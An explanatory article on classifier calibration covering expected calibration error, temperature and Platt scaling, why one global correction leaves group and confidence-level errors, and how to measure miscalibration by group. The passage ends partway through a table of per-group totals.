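# Why one global temperature or Platt correction often leaves groups and confidence levels miscalibrated

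## Calibration, expected calibration error and the two standard rescaling methods

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an e-mail to spam or not spam, or an exam question to one of its printed options. Most classifiers also give each answer a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the model assigns to that answer. In a binary task, which has only a positive and a negative class, confidence usually means the probability of the positive class. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and observed frequency. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers at 0.8 confidence, 80% of them are right.

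When a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, the standard remedies are temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which rescale the confidences without changing the trained model, using one or two numbers fitted on labelled examples. Both apply the same correction to every item, so they often leave errors that vary by kind of item or level of confidence.

### Confidence and the reliability diagram

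*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) defines perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Testing this requires many predictions. One dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but a long run of such forecasts can show whether it rains after about 80% of them.

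Meteorologists checked forecasts this way long before machine learning existed. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten-point probability ranges. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts in the 20–29% range, or 23%, which is close to the forecast probability. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% range, or 53%, which is somewhat higher than forecast.

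The calibration literature now calls Hallenbeck's ranges "bins". A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis (in a binary task, the fraction of positives). The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal shows overconfidence, since mean confidence exceeds accuracy in that bin, and a point above it shows underconfidence. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, measures the vertical distance from the diagonal and is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

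In a binary reliability diagram, points above the diagonal at predicted probabilities below 0.5 show overconfidence in the negative class rather than underconfidence. For example, a model that gives the positive class a probability of 0.05 when its true frequency is 0.20 is too sure of the negative class.

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of items. Either way, the plain diagram does not show how many items each point represents, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few cases.

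### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With n items in all and n_m of them in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|.

Take 1,000 answers from an invented model, sorted into three bins:

| Bin | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Share × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
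| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.81 | 0.75 | +0.06 | 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 | 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.066. The signed gap over all 1,000 answers is smaller, at 0.050, because the underconfident bottom bin offsets part of the overconfidence above it. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before adding, which prevents cancellation between bins, but overconfident and underconfident answers within the same bin can still offset each other. The result also depends on where the bin edges fall.

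A low ECE does not make a model useful. If 60% of e-mails are spam, a filter that gives every message a 0.6 probability of being spam has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish spam from legitimate e-mail.

### Logits, log loss and the Brier score

Both rescaling methods work most naturally on logits. The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.20 at 0.9, 4.60 at 0.99 and −2.20 at 0.1. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)), turns a logit back into a probability.

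"Logit" also refers to each of the raw scores z_1, …, z_K that a neural network with K classes computes. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(z_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. With two classes, softmax gives the first class the probability σ(z_1 − z_2), so the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the first class, which is its logit in the first sense.

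Both methods minimise log loss rather than ECE. Log loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. In a two-option task, an answer at 0.8 has a log loss of 0.22 if it is right and 1.61 if it is wrong, because the true outcome then had a probability of only 0.2. The main alternative is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Brier's original formula sums over all classes, so scores run from 0 to 2, but Silva Filho and colleagues note that many people now report half that. Published Brier scores are comparable only when they use the same version.

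Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) gives the example of a 0.99 prediction for an event that does not happen. Its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its log loss is 4.6 on a scale with no maximum. A few confident errors can therefore strongly affect any correction fitted by log loss.

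Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the stated probability is the true one. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, Roitman computes an expected log loss of 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7, against 0.764 for 0.9 and 0.693 for 0.5. But neither score measures calibration alone. Silva Filho and colleagues split each into calibration loss, which comes from the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probabilities to items of different classes. In their ten-item example, a log loss of 1.12 divides into 0.29 of calibration loss and 0.83 of refinement loss. scikit-learn's user guide *Probability calibration* therefore warns that a model can have a lower Brier score than another and still be less well calibrated, if it separates the classes better.

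### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling replaces softmax(z) with softmax(z/T), where the temperature T is a single positive number. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Values above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and each approaches 1/K as T grows. Values below 1 push the largest probability towards 1.

In a two-option task, dividing the logits by 2 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The square root is 3 to 1, which is 0.75. The same arithmetic at three levels gives:

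| Confidence before | Logit | Logit divided by 2 | Confidence after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.91 | −0.08 |

One temperature does not subtract the same amount everywhere. Of these three confidences, the middle one moves most.

To choose T, a practitioner runs the finished model on a calibration set of labelled items held out from training and searches for the T that gives the lowest log loss. The model's parameters stay fixed. Suppose the model gives every answer in the calibration set a confidence of 0.9, and 75% of the answers are right. At T = 1 the log loss is 0.655. At T = 2 every confidence moves to 0.75 and the log loss falls to 0.562, the lowest value any temperature can give. ECE also falls in this case, from 0.15 to zero. Real calibration sets contain many confidence levels,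 so the best T is a compromise among them.

The correction must be fitted on items the model did not train on. A classifier does better on its training data than on fresh data, so according to scikit-learn's guide, a correction fitted on the training data would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Finding the temperature is easy. Guo and colleagues describe it as a one-dimensional convex problem, which has no false minima, and a standard solver finished in about ten iterations.

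### Platt scaling

The older method began with a different problem. A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with a boundary and scores each item by which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away. Such a score is not a probability and can be any real number. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trained the SVM first and then fitted a sigmoid that maps its scores to probabilities:

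p = σ(a·s + b).

Here s is the score, a sets how steeply the probability rises with it, and b shifts the whole curve left or right. Fitting again means finding the values, now a and b, that minimise log loss over held-out labelled items.

Platt fitted the curve to smoothed targets instead of the labels 1 and 0. The targets are (N₊+1)/(N₊+2) for positives and 1/(N₋+2) for negatives, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. With 50 of each, the targets are about 0.98 and 0.02. Without this smoothing, a small set whose scores happened to separate the classes perfectly would drive the curve towards a vertical step and every probability towards 0 or 1. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, sets out the smoothing in full and proves that the fitting problem is convex.

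In a binary task, temperature scaling is Platt scaling applied to the logit with a = 1/T and b = 0. The shift b can move an item's predicted probability across 0.5 and so change the predicted class, which temperature scaling never does.

People apply Platt scaling to different inputs under the same name. Platt used raw SVM scores. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, used the method to correct the predicted probabilities of other kinds of learner, and Guo and colleagues define it on a network's logits. Descriptions differ even within scikit-learn. The stable guide describes fitting a sigmoid to the classifier's decision scores or probabilities, while the development documentation for *CalibratedClassifierCV* describes a sigmoid method that converts probabilities to logits first.

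The corrections Platt scaling can make depend on whether its input is logits or probabilities. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves every confidence unchanged when the input is logits, but no setting of a and b does so when the input is probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that a logistic fit on probabilities will therefore miscalibrate a classifier that was already calibrated. A report of Platt scaling is incomplete unless it states which input was used.

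### How one global correction became the default

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks gave well-calibrated predictions, so they seemed to need little rescaling. Boosted trees, by contrast, pushed probabilities away from 0 and 1, and naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that the deep networks of their day were more accurate than earlier ones but mostly overconfident. They explained that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower log loss further only by raising its confidence in them. In one training run on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the same test data rose.

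They then compared six ways of correcting confidences after training, on image and text classifiers, and measured ECE with 15 bins. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%. ECE fell by a smaller proportion for a classifier of newsgroup texts, from 8.02% to 4.11%, and rose slightly for Reuters news articles, from an already low 0.85% to 0.91%.

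The more flexible methods mostly did no better, and one did much worse. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, raised ECE on the same CIFAR-100 network to 25.49% because its thousands of parameters overfitted the calibration set of 5,000 images. Vector scaling, which allows each class its own multiplier, learned nearly equal multipliers, so it in effect applied a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional".

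That conclusion has since been influential, but the evidence for it is narrower than its wording suggests. The networks were from the 2017 era, the calibration and test items came from the same distribution, and the ECE figures pooled all test items. A pooled ECE of 1.26% is compatible with much larger errors within particular classes or kinds of image, provided those errors offset one another.

Both rescaling methods still have the practical advantage of needing few labels, because they fit only one or two parameters. The smallest calibration set in Guo and colleagues' 2017 experiments held 872 film-review sentences. scikit-learn's guide recommends Platt's sigmoid for small samples and says that isotonic regression, which fits an arbitrary non-decreasing step function, is likely to match or beat it only above roughly 1,000 items. Temperature scaling also leaves accuracy unchanged, because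 dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. The binning methods that Guo and colleagues tested tended to change some predicted classes and lower accuracy.

### Group error and bin error

A group is a set of items defined by something other than confidence, such as a topic, a language, a type of question or a population of patients. Group error is miscalibration that differs between groups. Suppose a model answers 500 geography questions and 500 law questions, all at a confidence of 0.8, and gets 90% of the geography and 70% of the law right. The signed gap is −0.10 in geography and +0.10 in law. Pooled accuracy is 80%, so the reliability diagram's only point is on the diagonal and ECE is zero. But the model gets 30% of the legal questions wrong, while its stated confidence implies 20%.

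Bin error is miscalibration that differs between confidence levels, and it can occur even without groups. Suppose the same model answers 1,000 geography questions, half at 0.6 confidence and half at 0.95, and gets 70% of the first half and 85% of the second right. The signed gaps are again −0.10 and +0.10, and they cancel in the overall mean. But ECE is 0.10 because the errors fall in separate bins, and the reliability diagram shows both. In the earlier example, the law and geography answers shared a bin, so their errors could be separated only with a record of each question's topic.

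## What one scale and one shift can and cannot correct

The limits of temperature scaling and Platt scaling are easy to see on a reliability diagram with logits on both axes. Each point's horizontal position is the logit z of the stated confidence, and its height is the logit of the observed frequency. A calibrated model's points still lie on the diagonal.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) call the curve behind these points the classifier's true calibration map in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*. The map, c*(p) = E[Y | P̂ = p], is the frequency of the event among all items to which the model gives probability p. The event can be that the item belongs to the positive class or, in a task with many classes, that the model's answer is correct. A correction that depends on confidence alone is an estimate of this curve, and each method allows only certain shapes.

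### Two corrections as straight lines

With q for the corrected probability, the two methods are:

- temperature scaling: logit(q) = z/T
- Platt scaling on logits: logit(q) = a·z + b

Temperature scaling is a line through the origin with slope 1/T. Platt scaling on logits can be any line.

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by T, so a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A T above 1 moves every other probability toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them all away from it, so no temperature can lower a confidence of 0.95 and also raise one of 0.60. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b. When a is not 1, it leaves z = b/(1−a) unchanged and can raise probabilities on one side of that point and lower them on the other, but it cannot change direction anywhere else.

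In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the one-parameter line to the statistician David Cox, who used its slope in 1958 to test whether binary probabilities were calibrated. Cox took a slope above 1 to mean that the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough".

Platt scaling can fully correct some real errors, because the correct logit is a straight-line function of the model's logit. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on all its fraudulent payments but only one in a hundred of its legitimate ones, a common step called undersampling. The odds of fraud in the training data are then 100 times the true odds, so a model that learns them correctly produces logits that are all too high by ln 100, or 4.61. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −4.61 removes the entire error, turning a stated 0.5 into 0.0099. Temperature scaling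 cannot make this shift. Platt scaling must be applied to logits for this to work. In the simulations of *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024), Platt scaling on raw probabilities tended to do poorly. Converting the probabilities to logits first largely fixed this, and only the exact analytical correction did better.

A line is also the right shape when the scores s within each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ². *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) cites this assumption as a justification for Platt's formula. With class means μ₁ and μ₀, dividing one normal density by the other cancels the squared terms and leaves

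log-odds of the positive class = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²)·s + a constant.

If the variances differ, a term in s² remains and the true curve bends. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling converges to a calibrated predictor as the held-out set grows. That guarantee covers a linear score in a particular high-dimensional setting and doesn't extend to arbitrary networks.

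### What the fit guarantees

The conditions that a fitted line must satisfy follow from one derivative. Write u = a·z + b for the corrected logit and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The log loss of one item is ln(1 + e^u) − y·u, and its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − y, which is q − y. Changing a moves u by z per unit, and changing b moves it by 1. At the minimum both derivatives of the total loss are zero, so over the calibration set

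- Σ (q − y)·z = 0, from the scale
- Σ (q − y) = 0, from the shift

Temperature scaling has only the scale, so it satisfies only the first equation. Platt scaling satisfies both, and the second makes mean confidence equal to the observed frequency. (Platt's smoothed targets change this slightly in small samples.)

Each equation is a single sum over the whole calibration set, so errors of opposite sign can cancel and neither equation constrains any one group or bin. The first sum also weights each error by the item's logit. The logit is 4.60 at a predicted probability of 0.99 and 0.41 at 0.60, so the same error counts about eleven times as much at 0.99.

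In Mattei and Loureiro's version of the temperature condition, which holds for any number of classes, the average log loss on the calibration set at the best T equals the average log loss the rescaled model would have if its own probabilities were true. They also note that if the model classifies every item correctly, as can happen with a small calibration set, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T pushes every answer towards certainty. Requiring T to be at least 1 or adding a little smoothing prevents this.

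A fitted temperature of 1 is therefore weak evidence of calibration, since it shows only that the first sum was already zero. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports a best temperature of 1.0 for three classifiers of toxic comments, each trained by a different method. The conventionally trained classifier was well calibrated overall but had disparities between identity subgroups, which temperature scaling did not change. A second classifier, trained on reweighted examples, had miscalibration concentrated in those subgroups, and temperature scaling did not change this either.

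Medical statisticians have names for what a fitted line does and doesn't secure. *Calibration*, an article on predictive models in medicine, lists four levels of increasing strictness, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies the weaker ones:

| Level | Requirement | Secured on the calibration set by |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Platt scaling |
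| Weak | in addition, risks are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate (calibration slope of 1) | Platt scaling |
| Moderate | among items given risk r, a share r have the event | neither method in general |
| Strong | the same holds for every combination of characteristics | neither method in general |

Moderate calibration is what this reference calls calibration. Temperature scaling can miss even the first level, as the next example shows.

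### A curve that no line fits

In one example, three bins of equal size have confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 and accuracies of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90. Fitting to whether each answer is right gives T = 1.31 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.41 and b = 0.69 for Platt scaling.

| | Accuracy | Original confidence (gap) | Temperature scaling (gap) | Platt scaling (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom bin | 0.75 | 0.60 (−0.15) | 0.58 (−0.17) | 0.70 (−0.05) |
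| Middle bin | 0.70 | 0.80 (+0.10) | 0.74 (+0.04) | 0.78 (+0.08) |
| Top bin | 0.90 | 0.95 (+0.05) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.87 (−0.03) |
| ECE | | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Log loss | | 0.532 | 0.523 | 0.508 |

Both corrections lower ECE here, although a global fit can also raise it. Temperature scaling nearly removes the error in the top bin, where the logits are largest. But it makes the bottom bin more underconfident, because a temperature that lowers 0.95 must also lower 0.60. It also lowers mean confidence from 0.783, which matched accuracy, to 0.741.

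Platt scaling keeps the mean at 0.783 and does better on both measures. Its line crosses the diagonal at a confidence of about 0.76, so it raises confidence in the bottom bin and lowers it in the other two. But the middle bin is still about 0.08 overconfident, only slightly less than before. In logit coordinates, the three points have heights of 1.10, 0.85 and 2.20, and no line passes near all three.

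More labelled data would not help, because the error comes from the shape of the correction, not from noise in fitting it. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that any reduction in expected log loss is an equal reduction in the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true calibration map. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the fit finds the line nearest to the true curve by that measure. In this example, the true curve would give a log loss of 0.499. The log loss is 0.009 higher for the nearest line and 0.023 higher for the nearest line through the origin.

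A more flexible score-only map could remove the error by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. It would have to reverse the order of the bottom two bins, since the answers at 0.60 are right more often than those at 0.80. A map that never decreases can at best assign 0.725 to both. The merged bin would be calibrated, because 72.5% of its answers are right, but the confidence would no longer show which answers came from the more accurate bin. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that a correction that merges distinct scores can hide differences that the original scores revealed.

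### Groups that share a score

A more flexible correction doesn't help when the score doesn't distinguish between the items. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.80 to 500 chemistry answers and 500 history answers, and gets 90% of the chemistry and 60% of the history right. Pooled accuracy is 75%, so pooled ECE is 0.05. A temperature of about 1.26 lowers every confidence to 0.75 and brings pooled ECE to zero.

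| | True rate | Error at 0.80 | Error at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| History | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mean of the two groups | | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pooled ECE | | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The correction leaves the mean group error unchanged and makes the error for chemistry worse. On the medical scale, the corrected model has perfect moderate calibration and lacks only strong calibration. The log loss used to fit the correction also barely reflects the problem. It falls from 0.570 to 0.562, whereas a correction that used each question's subject could reach 0.499.

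No other score-only map can reduce the mean group error in this example. Let two groups have shares w₁ and w₂ of the items at some score, with w₁ + w₂ = 1, and let their true rates be r₁ and r₂. A score-only map must give both groups the same output q. Whatever q is,

w₁·|q − r₁| + w₂·|q − r₂| ≥ min(w₁, w₂)·|r₁ − r₂|.

To prove the bound, we first replace both weights with the smaller one, which cannot increase the left side and leaves min(w₁, w₂)·(|q − r₁| + |q − r₂|). By the triangle inequality, this is at least min(w₁, w₂)·|r₁ − r₂|. With equal groups and rates of 0.90 and 0.60, the bound is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Any output between 0.60 and 0.90 attains it, so the original 0.80 was already as good as possible on this measure.

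The bound is lower when one group is small, but the small group may be no better calibrated. With 800 chemistry answers and 200 history answers, the minimum falls to 0.06. Reaching it requires an output of 0.90, which is exactly right for chemistry but overconfident by 0.30 for history. Fitting by log loss would instead give the pooled rate of 0.84, which is overconfident by 0.24 for history. For any weights, at least one of the two groups has an error of at least 0.15, half the difference between their rates.

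This kind of error is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) separates three quantities: the score S, the calibrated score C (the average true probability among items with that score), and the true probability Q of each item. Calibration loss comes from the distance between S and C, and grouping loss comes from the variation of Q around C. Using squared differences, the equal-sized example has a calibration loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a grouping loss of 0.15² = 0.0225. The temperature removes the calibration loss, which is a tenth of the total.

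Grouping loss doesn't always lead to wrong decisions. *Beyond calibration* describes a calibrated classifier whose scores all differ from the true probabilities but fall on the same side of the decision threshold as they do, so its accuracy is the best possible. In the chemistry and history example, both true rates exceed 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 does no harm. But a user who wants to accept only answers that are at least 70% likely to be right would accept every history answer scored 0.75, although only 60% of them are right.

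A calibration curve does not show these differences, so *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) compares error rates between subgroups of answers with the same confidence to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss in language models. Reducing this loss requires giving the correction another input besides confidence, such as the group.

### Ordering and the multiclass case

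In a binary task, temperature scaling preserves the model's ranking of items because it is an increasing function of the score. Platt scaling does too when the scale a is positive, as it is for any score that tends to be higher for positive cases.

The lower bound therefore also applies to groups that the model scores in the wrong order. Suppose the model scores chemistry answers at 0.70 and history answers at 0.80, with the same true rates of 0.90 and 0.60. An increasing map gives chemistry an output q₁ no higher than history's output q₂. The two errors then add up to at least (0.90 − q₁) + (q₂ − 0.60), which equals 0.30 + (q₂ − q₁) and so is at least 0.30. If the groups are the same size, the mean error is again at least 0.15. A map that reversed the order could correct the errors here, because the two groups have different scores.

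With three or more classes, temperature scaling still preserves the order of the classes within each item, but not the order of items by confidence. The corrected confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T)),

where r_j is the probability of class j divided by that of the top class, and the sum runs over all the other classes. It thus depends on the whole probability vector. Take two items with a top probability of 0.60. If the others are 0.39 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 gives a confidence of 0.52. If they are 0.20 and 0.20, it gives 0.46.

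Changing the temperature can even reverse the confidence ranking of two items. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), on models that decline to answer when unsure, gives an example with the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. The paper describes the practical scope for improving a ranking this way as very small.

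In multiclass tasks, then, the confidence after temperature scaling depends on the full probability vector, not just the top confidence, so the lower bound applies only among items that share the same vector. This does little to help correct group errors, because the same T still applies to every item. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature spreads out every item's probabilities, which includes lowering the largest one. If some answers are overconfident and others underconfident, any temperature other than 1 makes one of the two kinds worse.

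Replacing temperature scaling with matrix scaling adds no flexibility if the predicted class must never change. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K-by-K matrix and b a vector, so it has K² + K parameters. But Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) both prove that a matrix scaling which always preserves the top class is temperature scaling. The same is true if it must preserve the full order of the classes, which is a stronger requirement.

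Mattei and Loureiro's proof tests the map on a few simple inputs, with the requirement that it preserve ties as well:

1. When all logits are zero, every class ties. The output is b, so all entries of b must be equal.
2. Take three classes i, j and k. If only i and k have a logit of 1 and the rest have 0, then i and k tie, and the outputs of rows i and k must be equal. If j also has a logit of 1, they must still be equal. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that rows i and k have the same entry in column j. All the off-diagonal entries of a column are therefore equal.
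3. When all logits are 1, every row of W must have the same sum. The diagonal entry of each column then exceeds the other entries in that column by the same amount β, and β must be positive for the top class to stay on top.

The map is therefore βz plus a number that is the same for every class. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so what remains is softmax(βz), or temperature scaling with T = 1/β. (For two classes, the second step isn't needed.)

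Dropping the guarantee can make predictions much worse. Kirscher and colleagues tested unconstrained matrix scaling on segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image or voxel of a scan. It reduced the Dice score, a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, from 79.4 to 73.4 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and from 76.9 to 68.4 on BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans.

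They get around the theorem by fitting a separate matrix for each predicted class, under constraints that preserve the order. The combined map is not affine, so the proof doesn't apply. The benefit varied by dataset. On the brain scans, a calibration error that gives more weight to regions near tumour boundaries was 0.030 with these maps and 0.048 with one temperature. On Cityscapes, both methods scored 0.079 on that measure, and the single temperature had the lower ECE, 0.012 against 0.035. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) also uses non-affine maps, but it chooses an increasing function based on each input and applies it to all of that input's logits.

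The brain scans also show how the most numerous items can dominate a global fit. Most voxels are easy background, and one temperature cut ECE from 0.340 to 0.007. But when Kirscher and colleagues gave every confidence bin equal weight, the same temperature raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.096 to 0.167.

### Classes that overlap

Sometimes the missing information is in the logits of other classes. Classes overlap when the same input can belong to more than one, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Disagreement between human annotators is a related case. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that if annotators split evenly, a model with high confidence in one class isn't meaningfully calibrated, even when that class matches the majority vote.

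Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that for some models no temperature can correct the resulting overconfidence. They make assumptions about both the data and the model:

- The k classes are roughly balanced. A constant fraction of them overlap with at least one other class, and with no more than a fixed number. Each of these has at least a share 1 − α of its probability in an overlapping region.
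- The model fits its training data with a wide margin. At each training point the logit of the labelled class exceeds every other logit by more than log k, while the other logits differ among themselves by no more than a constant.
- The model is locally smooth. Around a sizeable share of the training points in each overlapping region, the logit of the labelled class changes little within a small neighbourhood.

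The theorem holds even when T is chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution, which is never available in practice. The expected KL divergence between the true class probabilities and the model's is still at least of order (1 − α − 1/k)·log k. When the overlap is substantial, this bound grows with the number of classes at the same rate as the error of a model that gives every class probability 1/k. When α is close to 1, both the overlap and the bound almost disappear.

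A numerical example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose there are 100 classes and a region where A and B are equally likely, so the correct probability of B is 0.5. Near a training point labelled A, with no B point close by, the model has learned a logit of, say, 10 for A and about 0 for every other class. At T = 1, it gives B a probability of about 0.00005. Raising T increases this probability, but a single scale cannot separate B from the 98 wrong classes with the same logit. Their probabilities rise equally, so B's can approach 0.01 but never exceed it. When B is the true class, the log loss is therefore at least 4.6, compared with 0.69 for the correct probability.

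The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the remaining logits lie close together. It would not apply to a network that gave B a clearly higher logit than the other wrong classes. To support their assumptions, Chidambaram and Ge report the mean largest and second-largest logits on training data, which are 18.6 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures support the wide margin but don't show how close together the remaining logits lie.

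They also prove a positive result for Mixup training, which uses weighted averages of pairs of examples, with labels averaged in the same proportions. Mixup therefore constrains predictions between the training points as well as at them. Under further assumptions, a version that mixes more points at once keeps the divergence below a constant however much the classes overlap.

Their experiments compared Mixup with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. In the first, they drew two classes of points from 300-dimensional normal distributions and moved the means closer together across three settings, in which the best possible classifier would be right about 98%, 67% and 53% of the time. ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 and then 0.47 after temperature scaling, and from 0.12 to 0.15 and then 0.19 with Mixup. In a second set of experiments, they created overlap in image datasets by swapping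 labels between pairs of classes. With 50% label noise on CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.55 after temperature scaling and 0.18 with Mixup.

These results are weaker evidence against temperature scaling than they appear. A very high temperature gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K, so the log loss on any data is close to ln K, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. The best temperature can't have a higher loss than that on its calibration set, and its loss should be about the same on new data from the same distribution. Yet the reported test losses after temperature scaling are 3.73 and 4.30 for the two closer pairs of normal distributions, and 5.95 for CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. Temperature scaling also reduced log loss by about 9% in all nine image experiments, regardless of dataset or noise level. This suggests that the search for the temperature stopped early.

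Chidambaram and Ge also trained their networks to zero training error without the usual regularisation. They say this is why their ECE figures barely improved while Guo and colleagues' figures improved a great deal. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, but how often ordinary networks meet its assumptions remains open.

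## Measuring error by group and by confidence level

To find group errors that cancel in pooled ECE, as in the chemistry and history example, an evaluator needs to know each item's confidence, its group and whether the answer was right. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Choose the groups, and the smallest group worth reporting, before looking at any results.
2. Tabulate the number of items, accuracy, mean confidence and signed gap for each group, and for each cell (one group within one confidence bin).
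3. Report pooled ECE beside macro-ECE, which averages the ECEs of the separate groups with equal weight, and beside the ECE of the worst group.
4. Compare every value with what a perfectly calibrated model would score by chance on the same number of items.

Items can be grouped by any recorded attribute other than confidence, such as topic, language or number of options. The type of question often matters. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user. One version of Laya, an open model of this kind, was overconfident about whether an e-mail was phishing (best temperature 2.15) but underconfident about the kind of attack on the same e-mails (best temperature 0.23).

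Evaluators choose the groups before looking at the errors because some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. If an evaluator tests 20 independent, perfectly calibrated groups, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding the error threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will exceed it. Someone who picks groups after seeing the errors has in effect run many such tests without accounting for them.

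### An example with three groups

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 customer questions and gives every answer a confidence of exactly 0.70 or 0.90.

| Group | Confidence | Items | Right | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.70 | 300 | 228 | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| Billing | 0.90 | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Contracts | 0.70 | 100 | 54 | 0.54 | +0.16 |
| Contracts | 0.90 | 175 | 140 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
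| Warranties | 0.70 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Warranties | 0.90 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| All | 0.70 | 410 | 290 | 0.707 | −0.007 |
| All | 0.90 | 590 | 532 | 0.902 | −0.002 |

At 0.90 confidence, the model gets 20 more billing questions right than expected, but 17.5 fewer contract questions and 1.5 fewer warranty questions. These errors nearly cancel, so the pooled bin is off by only one answer out of 590. The group errors also nearly cancel at 0.70, where the pooled error is three answers out of 410.

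The next table gives the totals for each group. Its last two columns show the average and 95th percentile of the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have.

| | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Chance ECE, average | Chance ECE, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 700 | 0.869 | 0.814 | −0.054 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
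| Contracts | 275 | 0.705 | 0.827 | +0.122 | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
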